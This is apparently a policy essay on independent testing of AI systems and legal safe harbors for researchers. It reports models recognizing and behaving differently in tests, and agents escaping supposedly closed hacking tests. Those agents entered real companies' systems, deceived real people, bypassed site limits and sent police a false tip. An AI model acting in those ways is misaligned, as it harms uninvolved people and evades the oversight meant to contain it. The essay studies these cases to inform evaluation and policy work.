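OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so outside researchers who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier had no notice that their results might be out of date. The company promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

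### Counting Grok's images from outside

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could measure the problem without attacking any system or asking X for its internal records.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, covers about 20,000 images generated by Grok and 50,000 posts that mentioned it, collected from December 25 to January 1. Of the images, 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. That 2% figure is only a rough guide because AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate age, according to its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of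 Women and Minors* (2026).

Two larger estimates followed on January 22. The New York Times found that at least 41% of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women (Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X had sued over earlier research, estimated 65%, or about 3 million, partly because it also counted images of men and children. The center has a quarrel with X, but the newspaper's separate count supports its finding that the number was in the millions.

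The center's arithmetic is correct. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center used AI-assisted analysis to classify 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, then applied that share to an estimated 4.6 million images. If the sample was random, chance alone would change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. Mistakes by the AI classifier or a different definition of "sexualized" could change the total far more.

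Its estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children is less certain. That total implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, even if the classifier judged every age correctly.

The center also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves. An AI-generated summary on an OECD policy site, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), therefore goes too far in calling all 3 million images non-consensual.

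A tester with a copy of Grok and a photo of a consenting adult could have discovered in minutes that the model would make such images, but wouldn't have learned how many people would ask for them. Researchers can rarely count such requests, because most chatbot conversations are private.

Observing a system after release also reveals a flaw only once people have been exposed to it. AI Forensics published its findings on January 5, and X limited the image feature to paying users on January 8 and 9. By the center's estimate, Grok was posting an average of about 270,000 sexualized images a day. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

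### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly recognized this in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange (Fortune (2025)). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but saw this as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

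Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Apollo warned that the drop was ambiguous. The newer model might detect tests less often, or it might detect them just as often and mention them less.

OpenAI is similarly cautious in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing. In a September 9 update, it stated that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the results together with its findings on test awareness.

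Models do not always behave better when they recognize a test. In a 2025 experiment, however, Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting, and Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

In September 2026, Anthropic published results that pointed the other way. It put several models in a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when they had expressed the correct belief that the setting was simulated.

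A model may behave better than usual when a prompt looks like a graded test, or worse when the situation seems to pose no risk to real people. An evaluator who suspects that a model has recognized a test therefore can't tell from that alone whether its score is too high or too low. Access to the live system would help only partly, since a researcher's odd prompts can look like a test there too.

Models are less likely to recognize a test when it uses requests from real users. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models showed far less test awareness in evaluations based on production data, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. Those evaluations also revealed a new flaw in GPT-5.1, known as "calculator hacking". OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests from production, but outside researchers rarely have such data.

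### The case for keeping testers away

The best reason to keep testers off live systems is that other people depend on those systems and never agreed to take part in an experiment. A mistake on a test copy wastes time, but one on a live system can delete a stranger's files or send a message that nobody can take back.

Several incidents in 2026 made this danger much clearer, although they came from hacking tests of AI agents, not from outsiders probing a product. In July, OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The models escaped and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They took about 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged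 five days later that its models were responsible.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of company data. The two organizations Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the access. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, after scanning about 481 million transcripts.

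Of the organizations in these cases, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to being an independent evaluator. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations, in some cases by trying to deceive them. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

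In October, Anthropic reported less serious behavior on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form when they should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but one of its models had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). AISI has also stopped giving models open internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

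Two leading developers and a government institute couldn't keep their tests contained, so companies have good reason to doubt that an unknown researcher could. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general security monitoring caught the problem, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

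The same incidents are also evidence of what contained tests miss. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. The incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Anthropic is now extending its audits to runs of thousands of steps.

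The incidents support a narrower exclusion of live systems than many companies have. They show the danger of giving a capable agent a hacking task, weaker safeguards and a route to other people's computers, but they have little bearing on a researcher who asks a live chatbot for advice and records whether its answers are flattering. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it reported in July, so in this respect the live product was safer than the test setup.

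### If a small evaluator's agent gets out

Suppose a three-person nonprofit tests whether an AI agent can break into a mock company. It gives the agent internet access so it can download tools, as AISI did. But the agent enters a real company's system and deletes some records. Under the recklessness provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the nonprofit's staff intentionally accessed the company's computer without authorization and recklessly caused damage.

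Damage and lack of authorization would be easy to prove, since the agent deleted data and the company had never agreed to a test. Intentional access would be much harder to prove. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case suggests that a person, not the agent, accesses the computer, but the staff meant to attack a mock company, whereas Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the staff had told the agent to attack anything it could reach, and weaker if they had believed the test was sealed.

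Cohen and colleagues argue that disabling a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks supports a plausible claim of recklessness. They acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Even if a court accepted the claim of recklessness, the prosecutor would have to prove intentional access.

The nonprofit would find it harder to defend itself against a claim of recklessness now than before July 2026, because after so many public reports it could hardly claim not to know that agents sometimes leave the exercise. Vague instructions would also hurt its case. AISI's agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the institute's technical report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A written risk analysis would help, according to Cohen and colleagues, and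 so would strict limits on the connection and someone watching the run.

A conviction seems unlikely if the staff took such precautions and the agent escaped by accident. The company could still sue, though, and even a weak lawsuit could ruin a three-person group. Precautions also cost money. Anthropic now has a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*), and few small evaluators could build and maintain their own. Many might sensibly decide not to test agents with internet access, which would leave that work to developers and governments.

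### Safer ways to study the live system

Several arrangements give researchers part of what the live system contains without letting them loose on it.

| Arrangement | What it preserves | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts on the live service | Current model, routing and safeguards | Effects of a real user's long history; rare failures |
| Staged copy with production safeguards | Filters and tool permissions, with invented data | Later updates; behavior that changes when a model recognizes a test |
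| Data from consenting users | Real conversations and memory | People who don't volunteer; rare failures |
| Access under the EU Digital Services Act | A platform's own records, possibly on a large scale | Products that the law doesn't cover |

Test accounts are the easiest option. A researcher with two accounts can check whether one exposes the other's data without accessing a stranger's. Asking the same set of questions every day would also reveal many unannounced changes. With the right questions, this could have detected GPT-4o's flattery within a day or so of the update. The company would have to allow automated questions and multiple accounts, and testers would still have to avoid attacks that could spread to other customers.

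Staged copies are better for agents. The travel company in the earlier example could give testers its booking assistant with the real filters and permissions but invented guests and hotels. If an injected instruction canceled a reservation, no real guest would lose a room. The company would have to update the copy whenever it changed the product, and make it realistic enough that the model didn't treat it as fake. AISI plans a related compromise for its own tests, with fine-grained limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

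Volunteers can donate their chat histories, which may be the best way for outsiders to study memory and long conversations. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their chats often mention people who haven't consented. The samples are also small. If 1,000 people donated 100 conversations each, researchers would probably find about ten cases of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. They would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million.

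The EU's Digital Services Act could give researchers far more data. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. These companies must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on their services. With access to users' prompts to Grok and the original photos, researchers could check how many of the 3 million images were altered pictures of real people, though the records might not show whether those people had agreed.

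This right is only useful if companies respect it and regulators enforce it. X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research on AI-generated sexual images, according to the European group's head of tech research (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*), who called on the European Commission to do more. The law was also written for platforms and search engines, so it fits a chatbot that posts on a social network better than one that talks to each user in private.

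Companies can also reduce the number of people exposed before anyone finds a flaw. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before release. If it invited independent evaluators into that phase, they could test the real product while only volunteers were using it. The evaluators would need to be free to choose what to measure, because OpenAI's own small trial had tested the flawed model on real users and found that they liked it.

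## Proposed safe harbors and what each would open

Many software companies promise not to sue security researchers who follow their rules. Most proposals to protect AI testers would extend that promise to safety research, and others ask prosecutors or lawmakers to act. A promise protects a tester only from whoever makes it, so each proposal's value depends heavily on whom it binds.

### The 2024 safe harbors and the duties in return

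In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues drafted two commitments for AI companies to adopt voluntarily. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its disclosure policy. The company also agrees to treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws, bring no copyright claim over bypassed protections, and waive any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. The paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying", which normally means covering a person's losses, but the draft does not commit the company to pay a researcher's legal fees or damages.

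Under the technical safe harbor, a company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It can't restrict research just because the results may hurt its interests. It also has to offer an access program with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore wrongly suspended accounts.

In return for safe harbor, researchers must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt systems, destroy data or deliberately look at other people's information. If they come across such information by accident, they must stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

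Researchers must also test only systems that are in scope. The draft covers any behavior of those systems, including output that the usage policy bans, so a researcher could jailbreak a listed chatbot without fear of a lawsuit from its owner. But a company that left its supplier's model off the list would have no obligation to a researcher who tested it.

The technical safe harbor needs a way to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, giving their names, API key, institution, timeline and the banned topics they intend to test. If the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if they don't find one. If they do, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure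 rules. The company can still suspend someone who passes all three checks if it has other concerns, but it must explain why to the institution. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and within a fixed time such as 30 days.

This design would work well for a university laboratory but badly for someone working alone. The paper's main example is Reid Southen, a film artist whom Midjourney suspended more than once, and he might well have failed the institutional affiliation test.

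Companies could instead let universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each partner would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this would fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors in March 2024. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research, but few companies followed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several companies indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them.

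### Standard reports and broader programs

In March 2025, 34 authors, some of whom had worked on the first proposal, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It makes recommendations about both the researcher's legal position and what should happen to a flaw after someone finds it.

The authors proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, with rules of conduct for the people who fill it in. They also asked developers to run broad disclosure programs and to protect good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and account bans. Their third proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies and keep a public record of how developers respond. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) calls the center perhaps the most ambitious of the three. Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight Institute, says the authors also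 urged governments to favor AI systems open to third-party evaluation when making purchases.

The request for broader programs is the part most relevant to blind spots. A developer that followed it would accept reports of harmful answers and jailbreaks as well as stolen data, but only for its own products. A vendor would still need its supplier's consent to invite attacks on the supplier's model.

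The reporting proposal has made the most progress. By June 2026, some of the same researchers had built FLARE-AI, the shared reporting system, and several organizations had committed to receiving reports through it. The need for it is fairly clear, since only three of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let reporters stay anonymous, and many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. But the FLARE-AI team acknowledges that a better reporting form does not settle whether researchers can be held liable.

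### HackerOne's request to prosecutors

Company promises don't bind prosecutors, so in April 2024 HackerOne asked the Justice Department to extend its 2022 charging policy to AI testing for harms other than security flaws, such as bias, toxic content and misinformation. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) also asked the department to encourage shared expectations for outside red teaming and to adapt the legal rules for exchanging cybersecurity information to cover information about AI flaws.

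Granting the request would bring safety research under the policy, but the department could still withdraw the policy and state prosecutors could still ignore it. When CyberScoop reported on the subject in January 2026, the department had not issued the guidance.

### HackerOne's standard promise for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of commitments its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from the company's terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorized work.

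HackerOne's guidance addresses several complaints about older safe harbors. HackerOne advises companies to extend protection to research done before the researcher files a report. It also advises them not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection later because of a disagreement.

But HackerOne also tells customers that adoption "does not change the program scopes". Suppose the bank with a chatbot built on Claude adopts the AI safe harbor but lists only its website and mobile app as in scope. Its profile will carry a badge welcoming AI research, but the chatbot will still be off limits. If the bank adds the chatbot to the list, the safe harbor will cover only the parts the bank owns or controls, which don't include Anthropic's model.

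### Which AI companies have adopted it

HackerOne's announcement lists no leading AI developer as an adopter. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy suggests that the company had not adopted the AI safe harbor by May 7, 2026. OpenAI runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, and Google takes reports through its own program, so a HackerOne badge would be an odd way for either to promise a safe harbor. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered CyberScoop's questions about HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Smaller AI companies may have adopted it, and Anthropic may have done so since May 7.

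Anthropic's wording is weaker than HackerOne's in two respects. Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith, which HackerOne advises against. It also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws but never states that their testing is authorized, so the policy doesn't resolve a researcher's doubts about the law. Other parts of the policy are better than average. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws already reported. The company also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations.

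An Anthropic program that has since closed included HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, the equivalent promise for security research. The record for the bounty that replaced it includes no such commitment.

The Gold Standard's history suggests that adoption of the AI version, which customers have to opt into, could be slow. The Gold Standard dates from 2022, and HackerOne now turns it on by default for new programs, but only 29% of the programs in HackerOne's public directory had it in May 2026, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). That figure is only a rough guide because pwnkit, an automated testing project, has not published its raw data.

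### Protection inside an evaluation contract

Evaluators who already have an agreement with a developer can write protection into it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a clause that protects testing within the agreed scope and findings reported through the agreed process. The contract would specify what ends the protection and what both sides do if a court or regulator demands information. Negotiating these terms could make evaluations slower and more expensive to set up, especially for small evaluators.

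*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors that protect auditors and independent researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Developers could offer similar protection without waiting for legislation by publishing explicit permission to test and promising not to retaliate against people who report flaws.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has the most developed rules, but they protect only a small group of evaluators. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, but Meta refused.

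The Code's safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there were about 5 to 15 such companies (statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*). These companies must evaluate their models themselves and also have qualified outsiders evaluate them (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator (Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The second exemption gives companies little reason to help new evaluators become qualified.

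Measure 3.5 of the chapter covers models already on the market. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to them, and to publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, over the testing or the published findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

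This combines the legal and technical safe harbors of 2024 with a right to publish, and the companies accept it as part of showing that they comply with a law. But the company still chooses the evaluators, so the measure doesn't protect anyone who tests uninvited. The chapter also applies to model developers, not to companies that build products on their models. A signatory must consider the software into which others may integrate its model, but the chapter doesn't require the travel company to let anyone test its booking assistant.

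### Defenses that need no permission

Belgium and Portugal have changed their criminal law so that security researchers can sometimes look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's consent. Belgium has allowed this since February 2023, provided that people mean no harm, do no more than is necessary, report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and get the center's consent before publishing. Portugal added a similar defense to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It excludes methods such as phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and researchers can't seek any financial gain beyond their normal pay. The British government has said only that it is considering a defense.

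Unlike a company's promise, a defense under one of these laws can apply to every system in a product with four owners, provided that the systems are within the law's reach. However, the servers behind most leading AI models are outside Belgium and Portugal, and a defense in one country does not protect against charges in another. Both laws also protect the search for vulnerabilities, so they suit research into a leak of customer data much better than research into a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

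### American bills

In June 2024 Klyman and colleagues asked Congress for two changes. One would have expanded a Defense Department bug bounty for AI models to include unsafe behavior as well as security flaws. The other would have extended the safe harbor for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to cover research on AI platforms, which the draft probably excluded.

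More recent American measures mainly address testing that developers arrange or the government runs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. The same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program. Neither measure protects uninvited researchers from lawsuits or account closures.

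### The proposals against five gaps

The table assumes that the relevant company or government adopts each proposal in full.

| Proposal | Prosecution | Lawsuit by the developer | Lawsuit by a third party | Account loss | Upstream or live systems off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbor (2024) | Helps | Closes | Vouches for the researcher | No | No |
| Technical safe harbor (2024) | No | No | No | Mostly closes | No |
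| *In-House Evaluation* (2025) | Helps | Closes | No | Mostly closes | Wider scope for a company's own products |
| Request to prosecutors (2024) | Closes for federal CFAA charges | No | No | No | No |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor (2026) | Helps | Closes | Supports the researcher | Helps | No |
| EU Code | No | Closes for chosen evaluators | No | Closes for chosen evaluators | Opens models, not products built on them |
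| Belgian and Portuguese defenses | Closes for security research at home | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | Helps, since owners need not consent |

Longpre and colleagues describe their legal safe harbor as protection from civil suits only. It should also help against prosecution under the CFAA, because the company would have authorized the research in advance. GitHub goes a little further by promising not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy, which makes prosecution less likely. Neither promise can excuse fraud or the creation of images that are illegal to possess. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will depict child sexual abuse could commit a crime if it produces such an image, and another by sending the image to the company. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't accept this material and directs people who have it to the proper authorities.

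HackerOne's safe harbor is rated only "helps" for account loss because it offers an exemption from the terms but doesn't promise to keep an account open. A company could honor the exemption and still close the account for another reason, or because an automated system flagged it and nobody reviewed the decision.

### Gaps that one company can't close

A single statement from a developer can remove the risk that it will sue evaluators, and the developer can also protect their accounts on services it runs. The other gaps in protection involve people the developer can't make commitments for.

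The travel company's booking assistant depends on at least four owners: the travel company, the model provider, the cloud host and whoever runs the hotels' reservation system. A researcher who wants to test the whole product needs permission from all of them, since any one could object. Suppose 80% of companies had adopted a good safe harbor, far more than have adopted the Gold Standard. If each owner's adoption were independent of the others', all four would have adopted it in only about 41% of such products (0.8⁴). The actual share might be higher, because large suppliers tend to have more thorough policies, but every added tool or data source lowers it.

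Access can also depend on more than one company. The travel company may promise not to close a researcher's account, but the model provider may then see many jailbreaks coming from the travel company. If the provider suspends the travel company, all of its customers lose the assistant.

Live systems also contain users' private messages, which are not the company's to offer. The 2024 draft bars researchers from deliberately using other people's data, and HackerOne's definition of good faith requires them to avoid harm to individuals. These proposals therefore keep part of the live system closed by design. Researchers who want to study real conversations need the users' consent or a legal right to the records.

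Upstream exclusions are easier to fix because the owners are companies that already have contracts with each other. If the provider consents in advance, the travel company's safe harbor could cover the model too, and researchers wouldn't each have to negotiate. HackerOne's wording allows this only if permission from the provider counts as "control", so naming the supplier's systems explicitly would be better.

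### Cover for attackers

Companies worry that a criminal caught jailbreaking a model would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer this concern well for the legal safe harbor, because its protection depends on how people behave, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold stolen data or never reported the flaw could not rely on it, and the terms of service are unlikely to deter a thief anyway.

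The technical safe harbor carries more risk, because a company that hesitates to close an account may let an attacker keep using it. Registration reduces this risk, since the company can act at once against anyone who hasn't registered, but a criminal could still steal a researcher's API key or work at a recognized university.

A successful safety test can produce dangerous instructions, and in 2026 AI agents escaped from tests run by organizations with far more resources than most researchers have. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. The 2024 paper was more careful and called for empirical work on the trade-off. A company could reasonably protect tests of ordinary chatbots first and require advance approval for work on weapons or on agents that can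 act on other computers.

### Who judges good faith

A safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company that dislikes a finding also decides whether the researcher acted properly. Companies reply that someone has to decide, and that they know their systems best.

None of the proposals would give the company the final decision, but they are vague about who should make it. HackerOne tells both sides to seek agreement and, failing that, to look to common best practices. This helps with clear cases such as extortion, but it is less useful if a researcher publishes after 90 days and the company insists that it needed 120, because HackerOne names nobody to settle the dispute. The researcher may then have to settle it in court, which a safe harbor is supposed to prevent. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body for AI auditors, modeled on the one that supervises accounting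 firms in the United States, could supply the standards. The independent appeals in the 2024 proposal are closer to a working solution, and they could cover legal disputes as well as suspensions.

### The cost of reports

Some companies fear that more protection will bring more bad reports. The flood of AI-written submissions in 2026 makes this a serious concern, but mainly for broader bounty programs, because a promise not to sue doesn't oblige a company to pay for reports or even read them.

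Shared reporting could increase or reduce the work of handling bad reports. FLARE-AI requires only six fields and can send one report to dozens of recipients, so a bad report could easily reach dozens of companies. But its optional fields collect the details that developers need to reproduce a flaw, and a coordinator could reject a worthless report once for all recipients. The researchers who built FLARE-AI have not yet measured its effect on the number or quality of reports.

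HackerOne argues that standard wording lowers the barriers for both sides and spares researchers from interpreting many different texts. This seems right for the promise itself, but running appeals and reviewing registrations would take staff, so a small vendor might sensibly begin with the legal safe harbor alone.

### Whether invited access is enough

Developers can point out that outsiders already test their models by invitation and that a great deal of safety research appears every year. Invitations can also give researchers access that a safe harbor against lawsuits doesn't, such as to the model's raw reasoning or a version without safeguards.

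But Klyman and colleagues reply that much of the published research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess. Thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking the terms of service. An invitation also lets the company choose the subject, so it is a poor way to find problems the company has not thought of.

Non-disclosure agreements may also prevent invited testers from warning others about the flaws they find. Josh Gottheimer, a US representative, objected that an agreement Anthropic used kept organizations from sharing information about cyber vulnerabilities with others they trusted. Anthropic acted on the complaint, according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, a press release from his office. He has asked OpenAI and other developers to ensure that participants in similar programs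 can share such warnings too. An outsider who finds the same flaw through an ordinary account has signed no such agreement, but without a safe harbor may lose the account for testing the system.
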